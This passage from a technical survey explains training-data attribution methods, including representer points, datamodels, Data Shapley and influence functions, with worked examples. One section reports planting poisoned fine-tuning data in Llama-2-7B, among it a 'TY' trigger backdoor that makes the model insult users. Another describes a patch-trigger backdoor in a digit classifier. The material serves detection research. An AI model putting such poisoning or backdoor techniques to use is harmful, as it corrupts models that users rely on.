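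The decomposition also treats the activations as fixed, so it leaves out how training on a scan changed the earlier layers. Pruthi and colleagues note that it's unclear how to extend the method to influence through the lower layers, where a stationary point is harder to reach. They also object that retraining the last layer produces a different model, and explanations of that model may not hold for the original.

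### The same examples for every query

Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, showed that this last objection matters in practice. They explained the prediction for one CIFAR-10 test image using four penalty strengths, from 0.00001 to 0.1, and three different training images ranked first across the four runs. Nobody can say which strength is right for a network trained without a penalty.

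They also found that the explanations hardly depended on the query. Four test images with the same predicted class received the same three training images in the same order. *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (2023) describes a family of methods, including representer points, that multiply an example's own importance by its similarity to the query. In representer points, the importance comes from the example's training error and is the same for every query. Queries of one class have similar last-layer activations, so their similarities to a given training example differ little. The training examples with large errors therefore rank first for all of them.

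This casts some doubt on the antelope result. Yeh and colleagues saw the four recurring pictures as a clue to a shared cause, but the method would produce some repetition anyway. Still, a few badly fitted examples may really affect a whole class of predictions, in which case identical lists would be correct. Only changing the training data can distinguish these explanations.

The remedy that Sui and colleagues propose does without the penalty. They start from the finished weights $W$, take one small step uphill on the loss to nearby weights $W'$, and use the gradients and curvature there to write the original weights as

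$$W \approx W' - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H^{-1} g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$ at $W'$ and $H$ is the Hessian for the last layer. The inverse Hessian, which influence functions also use, reduces the dominance of examples with large errors. The four test images now got different lists, and the lists stayed the same when the size of the uphill step varied twentyfold. The method still assumes that training came close to a stationary point, which may fail if the developers stopped it early.

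In a test on pictures of horses and cars with some labels flipped, checking 40% of the data in the order given by the new method found about 60 more of the wrong labels than using representer points. The gain is modest. The test also ranks each example by its contribution to its own prediction, so it doesn't show that the lists for other queries are right. More varied lists look more like explanations of individual predictions, but they aren't necessarily more accurate. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is very close to an influence function for the last layer, and the two gave similar lists.

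Retraining experiments suggest that the last layer is part of the problem. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) compared gradients layer by layer in a small network that sorts news articles by topic. The average cosine similarity between the gradients of two different examples was 0.035 in the first layer and 0.23 in the last, so the last layer separates examples less well. They then scored training examples by gradient products from one layer at a time, deleted the top-ranked ones and retrained.

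| Layer used for scoring | Change in the correct class's score after deleting proponents (should fall) | Change after deleting opponents (should rise) |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Last | −0.016 | −0.032 |

When the scores were computed from the last layer, deleting the training examples they marked as opponents made the predictions worse. The experiment covers only one small classifier. It also doesn't test representer points directly, because its scores sum gradient products over several checkpoints in training. But it does show that an exact formula for the last layer can still poorly predict the effect of retraining.

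### Rebuilding the query from reference cases

The terms in a representer sum run over the entire training set, which makes for a long explanation. SimplEx, which Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, introduced, uses a handful of cases and doesn't consider training error at all. The user picks a set of reference examples, called the corpus, and the program looks for the mixture of their activations that comes closest to the query's:

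$$\hat h = \sum_c w_c\,h_c, \qquad w_c \ge 0, \quad \sum_c w_c = 1$$

Suppose the query is at $(1, 1)$ and the corpus contains patients at $(0, 1)$ and $(2, 1)$. An equal mixture of the two reproduces the query exactly, though neither patient is very close to it. Because the last layer is linear, mixing the two patients' logits equally also gives the query's logits. If the corpus had patients only at $(2, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$, the best mixture would be $(2, 1)$, at a distance of 1 from the query. This leftover distance, the residual, shows the doctor that the corpus can't account for the query. A nearest-neighbour list doesn't show whether its cases jointly explain the prediction.

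Crabbé and colleagues tested the method on a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, using 100 of the American patients it was trained on as the corpus. About five patients were enough to reproduce a query's activations almost perfectly. Averaging the nearest neighbours was less accurate, and got worse as more neighbours were included. Representer points did extremely badly, but the test restricted them to the corpus, and their formula holds only for a sum over the full training set.

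The corpus doesn't have to come from the training data, so a doctor can choose patients she knows. In one example, the network trained on American patients misclassified a British patient. The similar patients in an American corpus were all ones the network had classified correctly, so there was no sign of the error. In a British corpus, the most relevant patient was one the network had also misclassified. This can help a doctor decide whether to trust the prediction, but it can't be evidence of influence, because the network had never trained on the British patients.

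### Tracing unwanted language-model outputs

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes RepT (representation gradient tracing), which compares activations but also uses the error to find the training examples behind a language model's harmful or false answers. For each training example and each query, RepT takes two vectors from one layer: the activations at the last token (word fragment) of the prompt, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the response. The activations summarise the prompt, and the gradient indicates how the model's internal state would have to change to make the response more likely. RepT joins the two vectors into one and ranks training examples by cosine similarity to the query.

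If $h$ is the activation part and $g$ the gradient part, the score is

$$\frac{h_i \cdot h_q + g_i \cdot g_q}{\sqrt{\lVert h_i\rVert^2 + \lVert g_i\rVert^2}\,\sqrt{\lVert h_q\rVert^2 + \lVert g_q\rVert^2}}$$

RepT uses quantities similar to those in the last-layer factorisation, since at the last hidden layer $g$ is the output error propagated back through the output weights. But RepT adds the two similarities, whereas the factorisation multiplies them. An example can therefore score well on one similarity alone, and the one with larger values has more effect on the total. In tests on harmful examples, the two parts together did better than either alone.

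The experimenters planted bad examples in the fine-tuning data (data for a further round of training) so that they would know which examples should be found. One set trained the model to comply with harmful requests, another to insult the user whenever a prompt began with "TY", and two others to repeat false facts, such as that the symbol for silver is Na. The table shows the share of planted examples among the 100 top-ranked examples for Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters.

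| Planted data | Planted examples / total | RepT | Best gradient-based rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 250 / 5,000 | 0.996 | 0.425 |
| "TY" trigger | 250 / 5,000 | 0.999 | 0.085 |
| Silver as Na | 100 / 1,000 | 0.939 | 0.391 |
| Canada as Korea | 100 / 1,000 | 0.920 | 0.338 |

RepT took 22 minutes on the harmful data, and ordinary influence functions took 20 hours.

The planted examples did cause the behaviour as a group. The model complied with 0.53% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on clean data and 100% after fine-tuning on the mixture. But the test counts any planted example as a correct answer for any query of the same kind, so a method that returned the same 100 harmful examples every time would get a perfect score. Sui and colleagues found this same fault in representer points. The "TY" examples are even easier to find, because a plain text search for the trigger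 would find them, and the six rival methods didn't include such a search. RepT is good at recognising the kind of training data behind an unwanted answer. Finding out which of the 250 examples mattered most for a particular answer would require removing the ones RepT ranks highest and retraining the model.

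## Measuring influence by retraining on altered training sets

Leave-one-out retraining takes a whole training run to measure one example. Researchers can instead train a collection of networks, each on a random subset of the data. Each subset includes some examples and omits the rest, so the same networks provide evidence about all the examples.

### Comparing networks with and without an example

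Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, drew a random 70% of a training set, trained a network on it, and repeated this thousands of times. They then estimated the influence of example $i$ on query $q$ by comparing how often the networks classified the query correctly:

$$\text{infl}(i, q) = \Pr[\text{correct on } q \mid i \in S] - \Pr[\text{correct on } q \mid i \notin S]$$

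where $S$ is the subset a network trained on. If 80% of the networks that trained on a scan get the query right, compared with 60% of the others, the scan's influence is 0.20.

Of 4,000 networks, about 2,800 train on any given example and 1,200 don't. The standard error of the difference is then at most 0.017, and the same runs give this precision for every combination of training example and query. Feldman and Zhang calculate that leave-one-out retraining on 50,000 images would take millions of runs to bring the error below even 0.1.

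The estimate averages over which other examples are present, so it can differ from the leave-one-out effect. If either of the clerk's two copies of the mislabelled scan can cause all the damage on its own, leave-one-out retraining estimates zero effect for each, because the other copy is still there. In a random 70% of the data, the other copy is missing about 30% of the time, so each copy's estimated effect is about 30% of the full effect.

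### Rare examples that networks memorise

Feldman and Zhang wanted to know why networks memorise unusual examples, and even mislabelled ones, and whether doing so helps them on new data. They defined memorisation as an example's influence on itself. A typical photograph of a bee scores close to 0, because networks trained without it also recognise it. A photograph of a bee from a strange angle may score close to 1, because networks recognise it only if they trained on it.

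Their explanation is that image collections contain many rare kinds of picture, some with only one training example. The network can recognise a new picture of such a kind only if it has memorised that example. It can't distinguish a useful rare example from a mislabelled one, so it memorises both.

They trained 2,000 networks on subsets of ImageNet and 4,000 each on subsets of CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits). About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of images at random.

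They also looked for pairs in which a memorised training image raised the accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 0.15. They found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and only 35 in MNIST, where the digits vary much less. Of the 1,462 ImageNet test images in these pairs, 1,298 depended this strongly on just one training image. The two images in a pair usually looked alike, partly because they had to belong to the same class. But many pairs were much more alike than a shared class would explain, and nearly all those with an influence above 0.4 were near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs.

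To check the CIFAR-100 pairs, Feldman and Zhang removed every training image in the pairs and retrained 100 times. Accuracy on the paired test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounted for almost all of the drop in overall accuracy. This is strong evidence that the training images mattered as a group. The individual pairs are less certain, but when Feldman and Zhang repeated the search with two separate sets of 2,000 networks, about 82% of the pairs found with each set were also found with the other.

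They also tried a shortcut that was 720 times faster, in which they trained one network on all the data, froze every layer but the last, and retrained only that layer on each subset. This found 38 memorised images in CIFAR-100, compared with 18,099 for full retraining. The frozen layers had already trained on every image, so leaving an image out of the last layer's training removed little of its effect. Representer points probably miss much of an image's effect for the same reason.

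### Sharing credit with Data Shapley

The 30% credit for a duplicate depends on the arbitrary choice to train on 70% of the data. Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou proposed as a fair way to value people's data, avoids this choice by averaging over subsets of every size. It borrows a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of a joint project:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

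$D$ is the training set of $n$ examples, and $V(S)$ is a score for the model trained on $S$, such as its accuracy or its output on one query. The numerator is the change in score from adding example $i$ to $S$. The binomial coefficient is the number of subsets of the same size as $S$, so the formula averages the change over the subsets of each size and then averages over the sizes.

Suppose the training set has three scans: two identical mislabelled copies, $a$ and $b$, and a correctly labelled scan $c$. Let $V$ be the new patient's pneumonia probability. Having at least one copy lowers it by 4 percentage points, and $c$ always raises it by 6. To value $a$, we add it to every subset of the other two:

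| Scans already present | Change from adding $a$ | Average for this size |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | −4 |
| $b$ | 0 | −2 |
| $c$ | −4 | −2 |
| $b$ and $c$ | 0 | 0 |

The average over the three sizes is $(-4 - 2 + 0)/3 = -2$. By symmetry, $b$ also gets −2, and $c$ gets +6. Leave-one-out retraining uses only the last row, so it gives both copies zero. Adding the scans in a random order leads to the same result, because each copy comes before the other half the time, and whichever comes first causes the whole drop.

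The Shapley values sum to +2, the full difference between training on all three scans and training on none. Ghorbani and Zou derive the formula from three other conditions: an example that never changes the score gets zero, interchangeable examples get equal values, and when scores are added together, their values are too. The Banzhaf value, which gives every subset the same weight, also satisfies these three conditions, so we need the condition that the values sum to the total to single out the Shapley formula.

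Computing the formula exactly would take a training run for every subset, and 1,000 patients have about $10^{301}$ subsets. Ghorbani and Zou instead add the patients one by one in a random order, retraining after each addition and recording the change in the score. They average these changes over many orders, and stop an order early once the score is close to that of the full dataset. Even so, a single order can take up to 1,000 training runs.

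Data Shapley found the mislabelled examples sooner in all three datasets where leave-one-out scores had given mixed results. Ghorbani and Zou also valued entire medical centres whose patients had contributed to the UK Biobank, a large health database. One of the 22 centres, in Nottingham, had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but the Nottingham patients who developed the disease didn't differ significantly in age from those who didn't, which may be why their data made the model less accurate.

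Data Shapley divides credit among training examples but doesn't predict the effect of a particular removal. In the example above, each copy has a value of −2, but deleting one copy doesn't change the prediction, and deleting both changes it by 4 points.

### Datamodels

A method for predicting what happens when training examples are removed can be fitted directly to that task. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) predicted the result of training from a list of which examples were in the training set.

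They drew $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$, trained a network on each, and recorded its output on the query, $f(q; S_j)$. As the output they used the margin, the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, so a negative margin means a wrong prediction. They described each subset by a vector $\mathbf{1}_{S_j}$ with a 1 for every example it contained and a 0 for every other example. Finally, they fitted one weight per training example by linear regression:

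$$\hat w = \arg\min_{w}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(w \cdot \mathbf{1}_{S_j} - f(q; S_j)\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The last term penalises the total size of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero, on the assumption that most training examples have little effect on any one query. Without this penalty, a fit to 300,000 networks was less accurate than a fit to 10,000 networks with it.

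For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images. Their code could train 40,000 of these small networks a day on one machine with eight processors, so this took about a week of machine time. They used the same networks to fit a separate datamodel for every image in the dataset.

On new random halves of the training set, the predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the true margins, which Ilyas and colleagues averaged over 100 networks per half. This correlation pools all the test images. Some images are easy whichever half the network trains on, so part of the correlation comes from differences between images. They also report a strong linear relationship for individual images.

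The datamodels had been fitted only to random halves of the training set, so removing chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images from the full set was a harder test. The predicted and actual changes in model output had a rank correlation of 0.98 for CIFAR-10 and 0.94 for a set of satellite images.

Ilyas and colleagues then asked how few training images they would have to remove to make the network misclassify a test image on average. They removed the images with the largest positive weights, retrained, and estimated the number needed from the results. For about half of 300 test images, removing 250 or fewer training images (at most 0.5% of the training set) was enough. For a fifth of them, removing fewer than 40 was enough, whereas the best search using other scores, including activation distance, needed over 600. Retraining confirmed the estimate for more than 90% of the 300 images. Changing labels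 was more effective than removing images, and 35 changes were enough to flip half of the predictions.

Based on these results, datamodels are the most accurate of the methods so far at predicting the effect of removing groups of images, at least on average over training runs.

### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers can test any method that gives each training example a number in the way Ilyas and colleagues tested datamodels. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, which also introduces a cheaper gradient-based method, turned this into a standard measure, the linear datamodeling score. Take $m$ random subsets of equal size and retrain on each. For each subset, add up the scores $\tau_i(q)$ of the examples it contains, and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the actual outputs:

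$$\text{LDS}(q) = \rho\Big(\big\{f(q; S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\; \Big\{\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i(q)\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

The reported figure is the average over many queries. Park and colleagues recommend 100 to 500 retrained networks, but four subsets are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a method scores four training scans as $A = 3$, $B = 1$, $C = -1$ and $D = -2$, and retraining on four pairs of scans gives these results:

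| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Pneumonia probability after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A, B$ | 4 | 1 | 46% | 1 |
| $A, C$ | 2 | 2 | 38% | 3 |
| $B, D$ | −1 | 3 | 41% | 2 |
| $C, D$ | −3 | 4 | 30% | 4 |

Two of the ranks are off by one, so the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times (0^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 + 0^2)}{4 \times (4^2 - 1)} = 0.8$$

The measure uses only the order of the sums, so it can't confirm the size or sign of an effect. If we add 5 to all four scores, every sum rises by 10 and the order stays the same, but the method now rates all four scans as raising the probability.

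A high score is also weak evidence that the estimate for any single example is accurate. When a subset contains 25,000 images, one badly wrong estimate hardly changes the sum. More fundamentally, the duplicate scans show that weights can predict the outputs for random subsets well and still be wrong about deleting one example. In random halves of a large dataset, each copy is present about half the time. The probability is 4 points lower with a given copy and 2 points lower on average without it, because the other copy is there half the time. Linear regression therefore gives each copy a weight of −2. If nothing else affected the output, the sums of these weights would have a Pearson correlation of 0.82 with it. Yet the weights predict that deleting one copy from the full dataset would change the probability by 2 points, when the true change is zero because the other copy remains.

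Noise from training pulls the score in the other direction. If $\lambda$ is the ratio of the variance due to chance to the variance due to the choice of subset, and the experimenter averages $R$ runs per subset, Vary and colleagues show that the ordinary correlation shrinks to

$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

On CIFAR-10, where the ratio is 3.43, a perfect method would score only 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. Scores from papers that average different numbers of runs therefore aren't directly comparable. Two runs per subset are enough to estimate the noise and correct for it. With this correction, Vary and colleagues could reproduce the usual five-run score with a fifth to a half of the retraining.

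### When effects do not add up

The linear datamodeling score assumes that the effect of a group of training examples is the sum of its members' effects. Park and colleagues chose this rule because most attribution methods already assume this, explicitly or implicitly.

The model with one weight and two identical examples shows that adding up the effects of separate deletions can badly underestimate the effect of deleting examples together. Its output is 0.91 with both copies and 0.83 with one. With neither, it is 0, because only the penalty on the weight remains in the training loss. The two separate deletions lower the output by a total of about 0.15, while deleting both copies together lowers it by 0.91.

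Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested on real data how closely the sum of influence-function estimates for individual examples matches the effect of removing those examples together. For each of five datasets, they trained a logistic regression model and built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. Many of the groups contained similar examples, which should make the sums less accurate. They then removed each group and retrained. The sums usually understated the actual effect, sometimes by a lot, but they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases where this agreement fails, so they don't expect it to hold in general.

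Groups of examples can also be complementary, with each one useful only if another is present. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) built a task with both kinds of dependence. For each question, a small language model had to apply three relations in turn, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. The training data came in 24 groups, each teaching one relation. Groups that taught the same relation could replace each other, but a model needed all three relations to answer.

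A linear datamodel fitted to 1,024 subsets had a normalised squared error of 0.669 on unseen subsets. The best of the new models had an error of 0.071. It was also about twice as accurate at predicting the effect of removing every group that taught a particular relation.

The new models multiply terms as well as adding them. If $z_a$ and $z_b$ are 1 when the two mislabelled copies are present and 0 when they aren't, their joint effect is

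$$-4\,\big[1 - (1 - z_a)(1 - z_b)\big] = -4\,(z_a + z_b - z_a z_b)$$

No linear function of $z_a$ and $z_b$ can reproduce this. Heidari and colleagues fit a small number of products, each of which can cover many groups at once. A separate term for every combination of examples would be impractical, since 24 groups already have 16.8 million combinations.

The advantage over linear datamodels was much smaller on more ordinary tasks. For a seven-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on facts about sports and music, a linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance in results on new subsets, and a single product model explained 67%. On a news-classification task, the linear datamodel was nearly as accurate as the best alternative at estimating the contributions of individual groups. The additive assumption therefore seems a reasonable approximation for many datasets, but a poor one where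 a prediction requires several facts from different sources. It may work so well for CIFAR-10 partly because a random half of the 50,000 images usually contains some of each common kind.

An example's effect can even depend on data that looks irrelevant to it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which bad training examples had little effect on their own but a large effect once clean ones were added. In one case, a digit classifier trained on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, plus 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that had a small white patch and the wrong label "7". When new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 had the patch, the network classified 9.8% of them as a 7. Adding 9,000 ordinary, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training set raised this to 60.5%.

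Clarke and colleagues suggest that the network can learn to associate the label "7" with the shapes of the digits 0 to 4, because the patch always appears with one of those digits in the bad examples. In their account, the clean images rule this out, which leaves the patch as the best predictor. They got similar results with language models, though only with small ones and bad examples they had constructed themselves.

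This makes it hard to say which examples caused the errors. Removing the 500 mislabelled images would prevent most of the errors, but so would removing the 9,000 correctly labelled ones. Testing the mislabelled images without the correctly labelled ones would suggest that the mislabelled images were nearly harmless.

### Imitating subset training with STRIDE

Training even a few hundred large language models from scratch to measure influence is rarely affordable. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) still uses many subsets of the training data, but replaces each retrained model with a small adjustment to the original model.

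For subset $k$, the program changes the model's logits on input $x$ from $o(x)$ to

$$\tilde o_k(x) = o(x) + B(h(x))\,a_k$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation vector at a chosen layer, $B$ is a small network that compresses it, and $a_k$ is a matrix specific to the subset. The program learns $B$ and all the matrices together. It rewards adjustments that improve the model's predictions on the text in their own subset and penalises them for changing its predictions on other text. For a new query, it applies each adjustment in turn and records how much the loss changes.

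The remaining step is to estimate the influence of single examples from the results for subsets. The largest experiment used 1,000 subsets and about 11.4 million training examples, so ordinary regression would have infinitely many solutions. STRIDE uses the same kind of penalty as datamodels to find a solution in which most examples have zero influence. Similarly, laboratories can identify infected people from a small number of pooled blood samples if few people are infected. If a query depends on $s$ out of $n$ examples, the number of subsets needed grows in proportion to $s \ln(n/s)$. For 50 examples out of 11.4 million, that expression is about 617.

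In tests on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, STRIDE had the highest linear datamodeling score of the methods compared and was over 12 times faster than the strongest alternatives. Two features of its design make this result harder to interpret. STRIDE fits its adjustments to the text in each subset rather than to models retrained on it, so it relies on the assumption that a better fit to a subset resembles the effect of training on it. A term in the program also pushes the adjustments to have additive effects, which suits a measure that adds up scores but may cause STRIDE to miss the interactions that Heidari and colleagues found.

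### Scoring groups by the information they carry

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, address redundancy by scoring groups directly. Their score for a group $S$ is the increase in uncertainty about the query's output when $S$ is missing from the training set. They measure uncertainty by entropy. A trained network gives one output with no uncertainty attached, so they replace it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a bell-shaped distribution of possible outputs, and build it from the network's gradients. The entropy then depends only on the variance $v$ of that distribution, and the score is

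$$\text{information loss}(S) = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{v_{D \setminus S}}{v_D}$$

Suppose a query's output has variance 1 before training, and the training set consists of two copies of a scan identical to the query. If the measurement noise also has variance 1, the output variance falls to 1/2 with one copy and 1/3 with two. Deleting either copy gives a score of $\tfrac12 \ln 1.5 \approx 0.20$, and deleting both gives $\tfrac12 \ln 3 \approx 0.55$. The score for the pair is higher than the sum of the two separate scores, as it should be for examples that can replace each other.

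Finding the best group this way would mean checking every possible group against almost the entire dataset. Tailor and colleagues therefore use a related quantity, the reduction in uncertainty from training on the group alone, and build the group one example at a time. In the example, the first copy reduces the entropy by 0.35 and the second by only 0.20. A less similar scan that reduces it by more than 0.20 would come second, whereas a method that ranks examples separately would list the two copies together. For this quantity, adding the best remaining example at each step guarantees at least 63% of the reduction from the best possible group.

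In tests that removed the selected images and retrained the model, the method was competitive with influence-based scores. But the variance depends only on the inputs, so the score, like activation comparison, doesn't take labels into account. The score also has no sign, so the doctor can't tell from it whether a scan raised or lowered the patient's pneumonia probability.

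## Estimating the effect of removal with influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of removing a training example using only the finished model, whereas datamodels and Shapley values take hundreds or thousands of training runs. It calculates how the model would respond to a tiny change in that example's weight, then extrapolates to removing the example altogether.

### From robust statistics to machine learning

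The idea comes from robust statistics, the study of how much a few unusual data points can change an estimate. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) studied what is essentially the first derivative of an estimate with respect to the data. For example, if we give a little extra weight to one very rich person in an income survey, the average income rises in proportion to how rich that person is, but the median rises by the same small amount whether the person is a millionaire or a billionaire.

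In *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (1977), Cook developed a measure of how much each data point contributes to a least-squares fit. In *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* (1980), Cook and Weisberg warned that a fitted model may reflect the odd features of a few cases more than the overall relationship between the variables. Their book *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982) became a standard reference for such diagnostics.

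Most of this early work used small datasets. The 1980 paper had 24 data points and ten parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) showed how to compute the same quantity for models with many more parameters, and used it to trace predictions to training examples.

### Deriving the formula

Let $R(\theta)$ be the average loss over the $N$ training examples, and let $\theta$ be the parameters that minimise it. Now give example $i$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, so that the parameters minimise $R(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell_i(\theta)$ instead. Call the new minimum $\theta(\varepsilon)$. The gradient is zero there:

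$$\nabla R(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

This holds for every small $\varepsilon$, so we can differentiate both sides with respect to $\varepsilon$:

$$\big[\nabla^2 R + \varepsilon\,\nabla^2 \ell_i\big]\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell_i = 0$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ the second term in the bracket disappears and leaves the Hessian $H = \nabla^2 R$. Writing $g_i$ for the gradient of example $i$'s loss, we get

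$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon = 0} = -H^{-1} g_i$$

Removing the example means setting $\varepsilon = -1/N$. If the parameters moved in a straight line all the way, the change would be

$$\theta_{-i} - \theta \approx \frac{1}{N}\,H^{-1} g_i$$

To find the effect on the query's loss, multiply this by the query's own gradient $g_q$, as the chain rule requires:

$$\ell_q(\theta_{-i}) - \ell_q(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,g_q^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

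The example's gradient $g_i$ is the example's pull on the parameters. It is large if the model fits the example badly and zero if the fit is perfect. The query's gradient $g_q$ shows which parameter changes affect this prediction, since a change perpendicular to $g_q$ leaves the query's loss the same to first order.

The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. Suppose a model has two parameters, the loss has a curvature of 10 along one and 0.1 along the other, and an example's gradient is $(1, 1)$. Then $H^{-1}g_i = (0.1, 10)$, so the parameter in the flat direction moves a hundred times as far. The other parameter barely moves because moving it would raise the loss on many other examples. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (Cui, 2026) gives a similar formula for actually deleting an example from a convex model (one whose loss is bowl-shaped), and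 there too the flat directions allow the largest changes.

A positive score means that removing the example would raise the query's loss, so the example is helpful, or a proponent. This matches the leave-one-out definition with the loss as the output. Koh and Liang define influence as the effect of adding weight to an example, so their formula has a minus sign in front and helpful examples get negative scores.

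The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that $H$ has positive curvature in every direction. Both assumptions hold for a regularised logistic regression trained to convergence, but they usually fail for deep networks.

### A regression with three points

Take the model $y = \theta x$, with half the squared error as the loss, and fit it to the points $(1, 1)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(3, 5)$. The best slope is

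$$\theta = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2} = \frac{1 + 4 + 15}{1 + 4 + 9} = \frac{20}{14} \approx 1.429$$

How would the slope change without $(3, 5)$? The model predicts $3 \times 1.429 = 4.286$ at that point, so its error is $-0.714$ and the gradient is $3 \times (-0.714) = -2.143$. The Hessian is the average of the squared inputs, $14/3 \approx 4.667$. The influence function therefore gives

$$\theta_{-i} \approx 1.429 + \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{-2.143}{4.667} = 1.276$$

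The actual answer is 1.000, because the two remaining points lie on the line $y = x$. The influence function predicts the correct direction but only about a third of the change. It is much more accurate for $(1, 1)$, where it predicts 1.459 and refitting gives 1.462.

| Point removed | Slope after refitting | Predicted slope | Share of the change predicted | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.462 | 1.459 | 93% | 1/14 |
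| (2, 2) | 1.600 | 1.551 | 71% | 4/14 |
| (3, 5) | 1.000 | 1.276 | 36% | 9/14 |

The pattern is explained by the last column, which gives each point's leverage, $h_i$. Leverage depends only on the inputs, and the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes it as a measure of whether a point's inputs are an outlier among the others. With a single parameter, it is the point's share of the curvature, $x_i^2 / \sum x_j^2$. Removing $(3, 5)$ takes away 9 of the 14 units of curvature, so the loss becomes much flatter and the slope moves further. The influence function still uses the original 14, because setting $\varepsilon$ to zero in the derivation removed the second term in the bracket.

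For least squares, the exact change has long been known. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, write it in a form equivalent to

$$\theta_{-i} - \theta = \frac{1}{1 - h_i}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\,H^{-1} g_i$$

The influence function leaves out the factor $1/(1 - h_i)$, so it predicts a fraction $1 - h_i$ of the true change. For $(3, 5)$, this fraction is $5/14$, or 36%.

This can also change the ranking. If we move the first point to $(1, 2)$, the slope becomes 1.5. Removing $(3, 5)$ then changes the slope by $-0.3$, and removing $(2, 2)$ changes it by $+0.2$. The influence function predicts $-0.107$ and $+0.143$, so it wrongly ranks $(2, 2)$ as the most influential. Hu and colleagues prove that such mistakes can occur in ordinary linear regression, which many researchers had considered a safe case.

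Predicting the query's loss adds a second error, because multiplying by the gradient treats the loss as a straight line when in this case it's a steep curve. Suppose the query is $(4, 6)$ and we go back to the original three points. Removing $(3, 5)$ raises the query's loss by 1.96, but the influence formula predicts a rise of 0.17. Computing the loss directly at the predicted slope of 1.276 gives a rise of 0.36. The remaining difference between 0.36 and 1.96 comes from leverage.

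### When leverage matters

In least squares, the training points' leverages add up to the number of parameters, so with a million patients and ten measurements, the average leverage is one in a hundred thousand and the correction hardly matters. Basu, You and Feizi (2020) point out in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that, for a single example, the part of the effect that the formula keeps shrinks as $1/N$, while the next term shrinks as $1/N^2$. Removing a large fraction of the data makes that next term important.

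The correction also matters when a model has about as many parameters as training examples. In *Newfluence*, Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) fitted logistic regressions with twice as many parameters as examples to artificial data, with a weak penalty on the weights. For each of 100 new queries, they compared the estimated ranking of training examples with the ranking from retraining, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders. Influence functions scored 0.88. A version that divides by $1 - h_i$ and then computes the query's loss directly, as in the example above, scored between 0.99 and 1.00. With a strong penalty, both methods ranked the examples perfectly, because the penalty supplies most of the curvature, so removing one example barely changes it.

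Influence functions also underestimate the effect of removal on real data. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, trained logistic regressions to classify images, sounds and emails, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, and retrained. Influence functions usually predicted too small a change, while the rescaled estimates were close to the true values. They also added a single mislabelled example, a photograph of a car labelled "truck", and tested how well each method predicted the effect of removing it. The ordinary estimates were again too small. This error is a concern when searching for the clerk's mislabelled scan, because one odd example may well have high leverage.

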